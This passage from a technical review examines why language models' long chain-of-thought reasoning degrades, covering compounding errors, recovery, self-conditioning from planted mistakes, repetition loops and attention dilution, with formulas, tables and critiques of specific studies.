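That is a large improvement, but the decay is still exponential. A text ten times longer would have 900 key tokens, and its chance of being correct would be about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, accuracy falls as a power of n. If k stops growing, and the other tokens become error-free as context builds up, accuracy also stops falling.

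The paper offers little direct evidence that k grows slowly. In the best measurement it cites, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If that share stayed constant as texts got longer, k would grow in proportion to n. The measurement also comes from ordinary prose, where key tokens may be rarer than in a calculation. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, so its decay curves are based on argument rather than fitted to data. It gives good reason to doubt that the error rate is the same for every token, but it doesn't provide a measured alternative.

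### If the model can recover

The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Here is a simple model, as an illustration only. A trace is either on track or off track. At each step, an on-track trace goes wrong with probability e, and an off-track trace returns with probability r. If the probability of being on track is x, then one step later it is

x(1 − e) + (1 − x)r

In the long run this probability stops changing. The share lost at each step, xe, must then equal the share regained, (1 − x)r. Solving for x gives

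x = r / (e + r)

A trace that starts on track sinks towards this level. After n steps its probability of being on track is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^n

The table uses an error chance of 1% per step.

| Recovery chance per step | After 10 steps | After 69 steps | After 200 steps | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| 1% | 91% | 62% | 51% | 50% |
| 5% | 92% | 84% | 83% | 83% |
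| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The top row is LeCun's case. Any chance of recovery makes accuracy level off above zero, and a 5% chance is enough to keep it above 80%. The chance of a flawless chain is still p^n, but recovery allows a flawed chain to end with the right answer.

Models can recover from errors, as nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' continuations did after a false correction. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note that the snowballing argument concerns only how a model carries out a plan, so an external program that checks each step and backtracks could still get the right result from a model with a small error rate.

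A constant r is probably too optimistic, though, because *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* classed so many errors as traps. If an error becomes harder to escape the longer the model builds on it, accuracy settles at a lower level or keeps slowly falling.

When an accuracy curve levels off, the language model may be recovering from errors, but differences between problems can produce exactly the same curve. Miranda proposes testing whether a model with recoverable errors fits the data better than (1 − e)^n, but it could fit better in either case. Suppose the language model never recovers, and has a step accuracy of 100% on half the problems and 98% on the rest. The average is 99%, as before, and accuracy after n steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^n, the same formula as in the second row of the table. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator has to fit each problem separately or look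 for actual repairs in the traces.

### Why the shortest chain isn't the best

Compounding alone would favour the fewest possible steps. But a model that takes fewer steps has to do more in each one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, put both effects into one formula:

accuracy = α × [(1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM))]^N

- N is the number of reasoning steps.
- T is the size of the task, counted in operations such as additions.
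- M is the model's capability: the largest number of operations it can handle in one step.
- σ is the chance, at each step, that the model sets itself the wrong sub-question. In the basic version, σ is proportional to T.
- T/(NM) is the chance that the model gets the right sub-question but answers it wrongly. Each step covers T/N operations, so this chance falls as N rises.
- α is a constant that does not depend on N. The example below sets it to 1.

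With σ = 0.01 and T/M = 0.5, accuracy changes with the number of steps as follows.

| Steps N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Accuracy rises with the number of steps, peaks at four, and then falls, because splitting the task more finely brings smaller and smaller gains while each added step brings another 1% risk (σ) of a wrong sub-question. If σ were zero, accuracy would rise from 50% with one step towards a ceiling of about 61%. Doubling the model's capability moves the peak to two steps. Doubling the size of the task, which also doubles σ, moves it to six.

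In this formula, the error rate depends on how finely the model divides the task, not on how far it has got, so the last step in a chain is as reliable as the first. Lei and colleagues observe that the formula leaves out any dependence on the chain's history. Wu and colleagues also don't model checking and backtracking separately, but treat them as further ways of splitting up a task.

Their cleanest experiment trained small GPT-2 models, with five to nine layers, to add up long expressions. A control token set how many additions the model did per step, so the same problem could have a short solution with hard steps or a long one with easy steps. Accuracy rose and then fell as solutions got longer. The best length was longer for larger problems and shorter for models with more layers.

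The paper gives the accuracy at each length for problems with 24 additions. For a chain of N steps, the Nth root of the accuracy is the constant step accuracy that would produce that result.

| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Implied step accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 96% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 99.2% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 98.4% |

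Step accuracy is lowest here for the easiest steps, although the formula predicts that it should rise as steps get easier. Wu and colleagues normally tested only 100 questions per setting, so the dip could be chance. If the dip is real, it may come from errors in writing out the sub-question, which the theory treats as constant. They report in their appendix that the training loss for writing out the sub-question was about three times higher for one-addition steps than for twelve-addition steps. The experiment therefore supports an inverted U, but it doesn't confirm the formula's explanation for it.

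Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model further on these problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and its outputs shifted towards the five-step solutions. Also in their experiments, a six-layer model trained on solutions of the best length outperformed a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths.

The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. The researchers took 30 questions from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark for each of several Qwen2.5 models and drew 60 solutions per question. To vary the length, they put worked examples of three levels of complexity in the prompt. The most accurate solutions had about 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at the best length than at the longest.

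However, according to the appendix, the questions differed between length groups, so the selection effect may account for part of the 40 points. A separate analysis avoided this problem by treating each question separately, and found that the best length increased with difficulty (a correlation of 0.57 for the smallest model). Even in that analysis, the longest solutions may have been long because they had gone wrong.

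An inverted U, where accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, could also have causes other than compounding errors. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) starts from a different theory and also derives a best length that is shorter for more capable models. On its hardest group of AIME problems, the paper found no clear best length, though longer reasoning could still reduce accuracy.

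### Small models trained on long traces

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest accuracy losses yet blamed on accumulating errors. They trained nine models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on correct mathematics traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on three sets of competition problems. After training on 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B had lost about 75% of its original accuracy, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Both models' responses became much longer.

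The larger models recovered with more training. Qwen2.5-14B passed its original score after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so narrowly after 32,000. Two of the smallest models were still below their original scores after 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B had dropped from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues propose that the models first picked up the surface style of long reasoning, and that the extra length then gave errors more room to accumulate. The evidence for the change in style is good. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen responses with any self-checking rose from under 5% to about 75%, and these responses were roughly 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

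To test whether errors accumulate, the team wrote 400 arithmetic problems that need no knowledge or strategy, each with 5 to 15 operations. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 8,000 traces, its accuracy on these problems dropped by 30%, and its average response grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

This doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated errors, because training changed the model as well as the length of its responses. The trained model may just be worse at arithmetic, in which case it would also do worse in short responses. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy and length, but not the error rate per operation, which would have distinguished worse arithmetic from accumulated errors. The generation limit of 16,384 tokens also complicates the result, because a model that repeats "wait" until it reaches the limit fails even if all its arithmetic is correct.

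Under pure compounding, if training made responses six times longer but left the risk of error per token unchanged, the new accuracy would be the old accuracy raised to the sixth power. A model that scored 90% before training would score 53% afterwards. Comparing this prediction with the measured accuracy would test the compounding explanation much more rigorously than noting that accuracy fell as length rose.

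The larger models' recovery is also hard to explain by length alone. After training on 32,000 traces, Qwen2.5-14B scored 66%, well above its original 50%, with responses that still averaged 4,000 tokens. Long responses were harmful early in training but useful later, so either the reliability of the steps or the model's ability to repair them must have changed. Accumulated errors may well be part of what happened to the smallest models, but *Through the Valley* doesn't show how large a part.

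### Measuring the error rate per step

If compounding is the whole explanation, the error rate per step is the same at step 10 and step 500. Final accuracy can't confirm this, because several mechanisms produce similar curves. Measuring the error rate at each step requires a task in which a program can check every step.

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which the model keeps a running total. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the word's value in a list in the prompt, and adds it to the total. Their measure, step accuracy, checks whether each new total follows from the model's own previous total, even if that total was wrong. The line "75 + 26 = 101" in the invented trace at the start would therefore count as correct, although the 75 was a mistake. Scoring against the true total would count nearly every step after the first mistake as wrong. With a constant 1% error rate and no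 recovery, about half of all traces would then be marked wrong at step 69, and the error rate would seem to climb even though it was flat.

The steps also have to stay equally hard. The later parts of an ordinary math problem may be harder than the opening. Even a running total tends to grow, and adding to a four-digit number may be harder than adding to a two-digit one. Wu and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the last digit of every result.

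Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 2,300 steps in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A practical design is to run at least 100 traces and pool the steps in blocks of 25. Steps from the same trace are not fully independent, so adding traces is better than lengthening the blocks. Every trace should run to the same length, or the later blocks will contain a different mix of problems.

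The next step is to use the error rate from the first block to compute p^n for the longer chains and compare it with the share of those chains that are actually flawless. Predicting the share of correct final answers also requires counting the repairs and putting both e and r into the recovery formula.

A spike in the error rate at one position suggests a different fault. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to find a route through a graph in which several paths leave a central point and only one reaches the goal. Because training always revealed the correct route so far, the models learned to follow a path once they were on it, but not which path to choose. They failed at the first move, and the length of the path would have made little difference. An error rate that climbs steadily is a bigger problem for the compounding account, and Sinha and colleagues found one in models that answered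 without reasoning first.

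## Testing whether earlier mistakes cause later ones

In an ordinary run, mistakes accumulate as the context grows, so either the mistakes or the length could raise the error rate. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by writing the model's history themselves.

### Planting mistakes in the record

The running-total task requires no planning or outside knowledge, because the prompt gives every word a whole-number value from −99 to 99. The models replied with each new total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same drop.

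The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, but their accuracy slipped when they had to keep a running total. The size of each step also matters, since in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) a counter that only went up by one stayed accurate where this running total fails.

In the main test, the researchers filled in the model's earlier replies themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so length could not explain differences in accuracy.

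Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn even when the history contained no mistakes, which shows the effect of length. Planting mistakes in the history caused an additional loss, called self-conditioning, which grew with the number of mistakes.

In larger models, the effect of length disappeared but the effect of mistakes did not. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when given an error-free history, but they got worse as the share of planted mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as growing with model size, though a model that starts near 100% also has more accuracy to lose. A hundred turns of this task probably fill only a few thousand tokens, so the good scores on error-free histories don't rule out a length effect in a trace of 20,000 tokens.

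The measure checks each total against the one before, so a model that noticed a bad total and added everything up again would be marked wrong despite its correct sum. Models that answer directly could hardly have re-added everything, because without written reasoning even the largest failed when they had to add more than six numbers in one turn.

The researchers also limited Gemma3-12B's context to the most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer as they shrank this window. The method suits a running total, where the next answer depends only on the last total and the new word. It would fail in a proof that needs a result from 50 steps back. The result is also better evidence that the method helps than that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because a smaller window both removes old mistakes and shortens the context.

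### Why one mistake might invite another

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning follows from how language models learn. Training on existing text teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a method from worked examples in a prompt. On this account, there is no reason to expect a larger model to be immune, since it is better at predicting what comes next.

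*Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a related effect on multiple-choice science questions. When the context contained wrong answers to a question, seven open-weight models often repeated them. The researchers drew those wrong answers at random from the options, so the models were not simply making mistakes they would have made anyway. Every model became more susceptible as the number of planted mistakes grew. Having an answer in the context also made the models more confident, even when it was wrong. The running-total task has no fixed answer to copy, so mistakes there seem to have a more general effect.

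A small calculation shows what self-conditioning would look like in an error curve. Let e be the error rate with a clean history and f the share of earlier steps that were wrong. Suppose the chance of an error at the next step is

e + c × f

where c measures how strongly past mistakes matter. In the long run, the error rate and the share of errors in the history become equal, so f = e + cf, which gives

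f = e / (1 − c)

The table shows the average error rate over many traces when e is 1%.

| Strength c | First step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 5.0% |

The average error rate climbs early and then flattens, but a mild effect of length could easily produce the same curve. Individual traces differ much more. With c at 0.5, a trace that gets its first step wrong has a 51% chance of getting the second wrong, while a trace with ten clean steps still has a 1% chance of error at the next. An investigator can estimate c directly by planting mistakes in the history and plotting the error rate at a fixed turn against the share of planted mistakes. The slope is c, and any effect of length changes the error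 rate at zero planted mistakes.

*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that in ordinary runs, too, an error is more likely at a step that follows another error. This could happen without one error causing the next, because neighbouring steps may both be hard. Planted mistakes avoid this problem because the researcher decides where they go.

### Why the thinking models escaped

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace before each reply. In this mode, planting mistakes in the history did not lower accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

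Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model began each turn's reasoning afresh. The researchers read the traces and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so mistakes in those answers could not mislead them, regardless of training.

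The team also tested Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step. These models stopped reasoning when their earlier reasoning was removed from the history, so the researchers had to leave it in. They used a program to write this reasoning, including the flawed parts.

| Model | What it saw of earlier turns | Did planted mistakes lower accuracy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 and Gemma3, answering directly | Answers | Yes |
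| Gemma3, prompted to reason | Answers and reasoning | Yes |
| Qwen3 in thinking mode | Answers | No |

No model in the table both has had reinforcement learning for reasoning and has its own mistaken reasoning in context, as a model can partway through a long trace. The Qwen3 result shows that wrong answers from past turns need not cause new ones, but it doesn't show whether the same holds within a single trace.

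Prompting models to verify the previous total before continuing was not a reliable fix. Gemma3 improved in the early turns but ran out of context sooner. The thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

A very accurate model may avoid the problem because it makes so few mistakes. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Under the constant-rate formula, that is about one fatal error in 10,000 steps, so most of its traces on this task would contain no mistake that could cause later ones.

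### Cutting failed attempts out of a trace

Experiments within a trace usually measure whether the final answer is right. An earlier error carried forward is enough to make that answer wrong, so these experiments can show that mistakes persist, but not that they make the model more error-prone.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. In most of the models, shorter traces for the same question were more often correct.

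They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted wrong answers in all ten models on both sets of questions, more consistently than length did. When the researchers sampled 64 traces per problem on AIME 2025 and picked the one with the lowest share, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 percentage points higher than with a random pick.

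The gain from selection is weaker evidence of causation than Feng and colleagues take it to be. Choosing among finished traces changes nothing inside them, and selecting by any good predictor of success would raise accuracy. Their editing experiment is much more informative. They took 80 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, all with wrong final answers, and cut each one off at the end of a failed attempt. The model then continued each trace eight times with the attempt left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place.

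| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Summary instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, even though the model had already abandoned it. In three of the four rows, replacing the attempt with a summary achieved at least 80% of that gain. In the fourth, the first failed attempt by gpt-oss-120b, the summary achieved less than a fifth of the gain. A brief mention of the failed idea therefore did nearly as much harm there as the full text, which is hard to explain by length. Length remains a possible explanation in the other rows, because deleting or summarising an attempt also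 shortens the context. Replacing the attempt with harmless text of the same length would have been a useful control.

Sampling wrong traces probably inflates the effect, because it overrepresents the failed attempts that did damage. Many correct traces also contain failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues showed how large this bias can be when they measured lost answers. Most continuations still failed after the abandoned attempt was deleted, so that attempt was only part of what was wrong.

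*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* describes a similar test on mistakes that the model had not abandoned. An annotating model identified the "trap" in each trace, meaning the earliest wrong commitment, such as a false assumption or an unjustified leap, but not a minor arithmetic slip. The researchers then restarted the trace from different points. For gpt-oss-20b, 17.5% of restarts from just before the trap reached the right answer, compared with 6.7% from later points where the model was trying to check itself. Restarting before the trap also worked better for two smaller models. Removing the trap helped, but more than four in five of gpt-oss-20b's restarts still failed, so the problems were hard even without it.

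A method based on this restarts reasoning before predicted traps. With four traces per problem, it raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1.4 points for gpt-oss-120b.

### Putting bad reasoning into the model's trace

Researchers can also insert mistakes instead of removing them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, opened the model's reasoning with a passage it had not written and let it continue from there. They used four kinds of passage:

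- **Uninformative:** filler with no content specific to the problem.
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about a completely different question.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect:** reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

All four types of passage lowered accuracy in the main set of models, which were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages reduced it the most, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

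Larger models were better at identifying an irrelevant passage when asked to classify it, but not at recovering from one. After only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. Larger models in two other families also lacked their usual advantage. In 28 of 30 failures, the 70-billion-parameter model continued in the style of the wrong question. Nearly all of these traces included some reconsideration, but the model rechecked a step of the irrelevant problem without checking whether it was solving the right one.

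Adding "But wait, let me think again" after an incorrect or full-length misdirecting passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

Models can also adopt a small error when the correct working is beside it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed digits in the results of otherwise correct calculations and pasted the reasoning into the prompt. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao were scored as fully adopting the false result, while o3-mini was scored as fully resisting it. The test had only six such problems, and the altered reasoning was in the prompt rather than in the model's own trace.

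### A false correction that did little harm

Zhou and colleagues got a very different result from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They inserted this sentence at 90 points where the model's forced answer was correct: "Wait, I made an error earlier. Rechecking carefully, the correct answer should be W." W was a wrong answer, usually one the model had given to that problem in another run.

When the model was forced to answer straight after the hint, it gave the correct answer in only 32.2% of cases and W in 64.4%. When it kept reasoning, 93.6% of continuations ended with the correct answer and only 5.0% ended on W. Without the hint, 94.4% of continuations from the same points were correct, and the difference of 0.8 points is within the noise.

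Inserting a statement that the answer was wrong, without naming an alternative, had even less effect. After this insertion, 91.7% of forced answers were still correct, and 95.8% of continuations ended correctly. This suggests that naming a specific wrong answer caused the temporary collapse in accuracy.

The experiment favoured recovery because the model could solve these problems almost every time and its own correct working was still in the context. The hint also asserted a wrong answer without deriving it, so the model had no reasoning to build on. In contrast, Yang and colleagues' incorrect passages replaced the model's early reasoning, which left it no correct working to return to.

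### What makes a mistake last

Accuracy seems to fall as more reasoning is built on a mistake. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), every model became less accurate as the researchers gave it a longer piece of a misleading trace to continue. Feng and colleagues' table fits this pattern, since accuracy was lower when the model continued from its last failed attempt than from its first.

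The kind of mistake probably matters as well. A model can catch an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum, but if it has misread the question, its later calculations may all check out because the check starts from the same misreading. This would explain why reconsideration failed so often in Yang and colleagues' traces. Obvious errors also appear easier to reject than subtle ones. In Cui and colleagues' arithmetic tests, models were generally better at resisting errors when more digits were wrong.

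Training can change how long mistakes last. The failure-prefix study trained models to solve problems starting from pieces of failed traces. These models' accuracy fell much more slowly as the misleading prefix grew. But they also benefited slightly less from correct prefixes, since a model that more readily abandons earlier reasoning will sometimes do so when that reasoning is correct.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models struggle to recover from short, flawed openings, a problem it calls the "prefix dominance trap". On a subset of AIME problems, such openings lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score by about 20 points. Letting parallel traces share their progress reduced the loss to about 8 points. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, 44% of the traps began in the first fifth of the trace.

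Feng and colleagues, however, found almost no relation between the position of the first failed step and whether the answer was correct. The two findings are compatible, because a failed step in their graphs belongs to an attempt that the model abandoned, whereas a trap is a mistake that keeps affecting the rest of the trace. An early error may lead to a wrong answer mainly when the model doesn't detect it.

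An opening can also change the outcome without containing a mistake. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), forcing some models to begin with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", drastically changed the structure, length and accuracy of their reasoning on the same questions. Experiments that substitute a flawed opening therefore need a control in which the substituted opening is correct.

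*Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models* analysed thousands of reasoning paths and found that models got stuck in flawed patterns, some common to all the models and some specific to one. The researchers countered this lock-in with activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to the network's internal values while it writes. They built a library of these lists by contrasting different transitions between kinds of reasoning step, then used them to push the model away from the flawed patterns. Accuracy improved, including on tasks unlike those used to build the library. This suggests that lock-in shows up in the network's internal values and that researchers can alter it there. It doesn't establish that an earlier mistake caused the lock-in, since steering might also help a model that had started down a poor path for some other reason.

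### When the model repeats itself

Repetition loops, in which the model repeats the same passage, often until it reaches its token limit, look like the extreme case of self-conditioning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 76% of its AIME responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped on 37%. Most models looped more often on harder problems.

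*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of them, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their thinking modes. Loops of repeated digits occurred in every kind of model. Loops of repeated sentences were much more common in models trained to reason, and they often began when the model could not solve the problem but kept trying. The model restated the same ideas in different words before it began to repeat sentences exactly.

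Once a loop is under way, self-conditioning does seem to sustain it. Pipis and colleagues found that a model becomes more confident in its next token as it repeats itself. They reproduced this in a small network by training it on data in which one example in a thousand was an endless loop. The rare examples hardly affected the start of a response, but after a few repetitions the network became almost certain to keep repeating.

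But loops can begin without it. In another experiment, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to find a goal at the end of one of five paths, going back to the start after each wrong choice. In the training examples, the paths were chosen at random. The trained network was slightly more likely to choose some paths than others, and at temperature 0 it kept returning to the same ones and reached the goal only 44% of the time. With some randomness in its choices, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

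The network repeated a path because of a stable fault in what it had learned, which surfaced whenever the same decision came up. To test whether the network was instead copying its earlier choice, the researchers also tracked its second choice. From one visit to the next, the top choice stayed the same 80% of the time and the second choice 60%. The network never took its second choice at temperature 0, so copying can't explain why that choice persisted.

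In one real trace, a small model working on an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22 made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. The earlier mistake may have caused the later ones, or the model may have had the same weakness each time. Sinha and colleagues' estimates for agents (models that act through a series of tool calls) leave the same two explanations open. From written notes on failed runs, they judged that about 20% to 48% of failures on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, largely because the agent kept repeating a mistake. An investigator can tell the causes apart by giving the model the same decision in a context without the earlier mistake. If the model makes the same mistake there about as often, the earlier mistake did not cause the later ones.

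### Planting a mistake that nothing depends on

A test for self-conditioning within a single trace should plant a mistake that no later step uses. In the example sum of 47, 38 and 26, changing the subtotal from 85 to 75 would make the answer wrong even if every later step were correct. Adding a remark that 12 × 12 = 154 would not affect the sum, so any rise in later errors would have to come from the presence of the mistake.

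Each trace needs a matching version with the correct remark, 12 × 12 = 144, in the same place, so that the two versions have the same length and the same interruption. The investigator should choose where to insert the remark without knowing how the original traces ended, keep all the earlier reasoning visible to the model, and let it continue several times from each version. Scoring each later step against the numbers it actually used separates new errors from inherited ones. Repeating the test with one, five and ten wrong remarks gives an estimate of c for the model's own reasoning.

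## Testing whether length weakens access to earlier steps

A trace can go wrong even when every line in it is correct, if the model stops using a result it has already established. The usual explanation is attention dilution.

### How the share shrinks

Softmax is the function that turns attention scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each token's score, then divides by the total for all the tokens. Suppose a context holds n tokens and only one of them matters. Its score is higher than the others' by m, and the others all score the same. Subtracting that common score from every token leaves the weights unchanged, so the relevant token contributes e^m to the total and each of the other n − 1 tokens contributes 1. The relevant token's share is

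e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

| Tokens in context n | Share when m = 8 | Share when m = 10 | Share when m = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 43% | 85% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 16% | 58% | 91% |
| 64,000 | 4% | 26% | 72% |

With m = 8, the share falls from 75% at 1,000 tokens to 16% at 16,000, about the length of Qwen3-8B's AIME traces. The token's score is the same in both cases, but it has more competitors. To find the m that holds the share at a constant s, rearrange the formula:

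m = ln(n − 1) + ln(s / (1 − s))

So m has to grow logarithmically with n. Each doubling of the context raises the required m by about 0.7, and going from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens raises it by about 2.8. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) discusses Scalable-Softmax, a proposal that builds in this growth by multiplying every score by a factor proportional to log n.

Two other effects can shrink the share. The first is decay with distance, where the relevant token's score falls as it gets further away. If m drops from 8 to 7 in a 1,000-token context, the share drops from 75% to 52% without any added tokens. The second is distraction by content, where some other tokens score nearly as high as the relevant one. Ten tokens that match its score would cut its share from 75% to 9%, a larger drop than 15,000 neutral tokens would cause. Long traces probably contain many of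 these competing tokens, because abandoned attempts often include other versions of the same quantity.

### A proof that models must forget, eventually

An ordinary network cannot raise m forever, because its fixed parameters put a ceiling on its scores. Xiang uses this to prove a limit on how long a prompt can influence a model directly. The proof compares two prompts followed by exactly the same text, so that any difference in the network's internal values must come from the prompts. For prompts of at most P tokens and a network with L layers, the difference after t more tokens is at most a constant times

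P × (log t)^(L − 1) / t

for large t. The division by t is dilution. The logarithms appear because later tokens absorb information about the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay.

Xiang describes the bound as uninformative at the lengths measured in trained networks, because it is useful only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores at a given position. In the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, Δ was typically 17 to 18, which puts the threshold above half a billion tokens for a 28-token prompt. By comparison, a margin of about 11 is enough to hold a 75% share at 16,000 tokens. Trained networks can therefore produce large enough gaps between scores, but the high-scoring token isn't necessarily the one needed.

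Xiang also found that, beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7. At that rate, a 64-fold increase in length shrinks it by a factor of 10 to 18, whereas pure dilution would shrink it by a factor of 64. The text after the prompts came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to them, so the prompts were little help in predicting it. A reasoning model, however, keeps working on the same problem and can copy a result forward. In the example sum of 47, 38 and 26, the subtotal 85 from step 1 appears again in step 2, so the model can finish without referring back to step 1.

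### Measuring attention to earlier conclusions

Lei and colleagues tested whether attention to earlier conclusions weakens with distance, using traces from 60 AIME problems. A larger model marked five to seven key conclusions in each trace. The researchers inserted neutral filler, made of line breaks and spaces, between each conclusion and the answer, increasing the distance by up to 40%. In the last layer that attends to the full context, the average attention score between the answer and the conclusions fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B.

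They used scores from before the softmax, which was sensible because dilution alone would have shrunk the weights. But a percentage fall in a raw score is hard to convert into a loss of access. A 19.2% fall shrinks a token's weight relative to an unchanged competitor almost sevenfold if the score was 10, but by only 9% if it was 0.5. If every score falls by the same amount, the weights don't change. The figures also average over all the attention heads in the layer, although perhaps only a few of them attend to the conclusions.

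In a separate test, the team gave Qwen3-8B seven versions of the reasoning text and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

| Reasoning text | Tokens | Probability of correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | 16,731 | 51.2% |
| Full trace, then conclusions | 16,967 | 54.5% |
| Full trace, then question and conclusions | 17,109 | 55.7% |
| Conclusions only | 236 | 38.7% |
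| Question and conclusions | 378 | 27.3% |
| Random text, then conclusions | 16,967 | 12.7% |
| Random text, then question and conclusions | 17,109 | 13.1% |

Repeating the conclusions after the full trace raised the probability by 3.3 points. The prompt for extracting conclusions did not tell the model to leave out its final answer, so part of this gain may come from an extra copy of the answer.

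Putting random text before the conclusions cut the probability from 38.7% to 12.7%. The conclusions were right next to the answer in both versions, so decay with distance can't explain the drop. Dilution could, but so could the oddness of the text, which consisted of thousands of strings such as "xq" followed by a number. A real trace of the same length raised the probability to 54.5%, so the content of the context matters as well as its length.

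### Replaying conclusions near the answer

If distance weakens a model's access to earlier steps, repeating its conclusions near the end of the trace should help. In Lei and colleagues' method, a program waits until the model finishes reasoning, asks it to list its main conclusions, adds the list to the end of the trace and lets the model continue. They tested this on six models and four benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. For a verify-only control, they told the model to double-check its work but did not add a list of conclusions. Average accuracy without either method was 62.1%.

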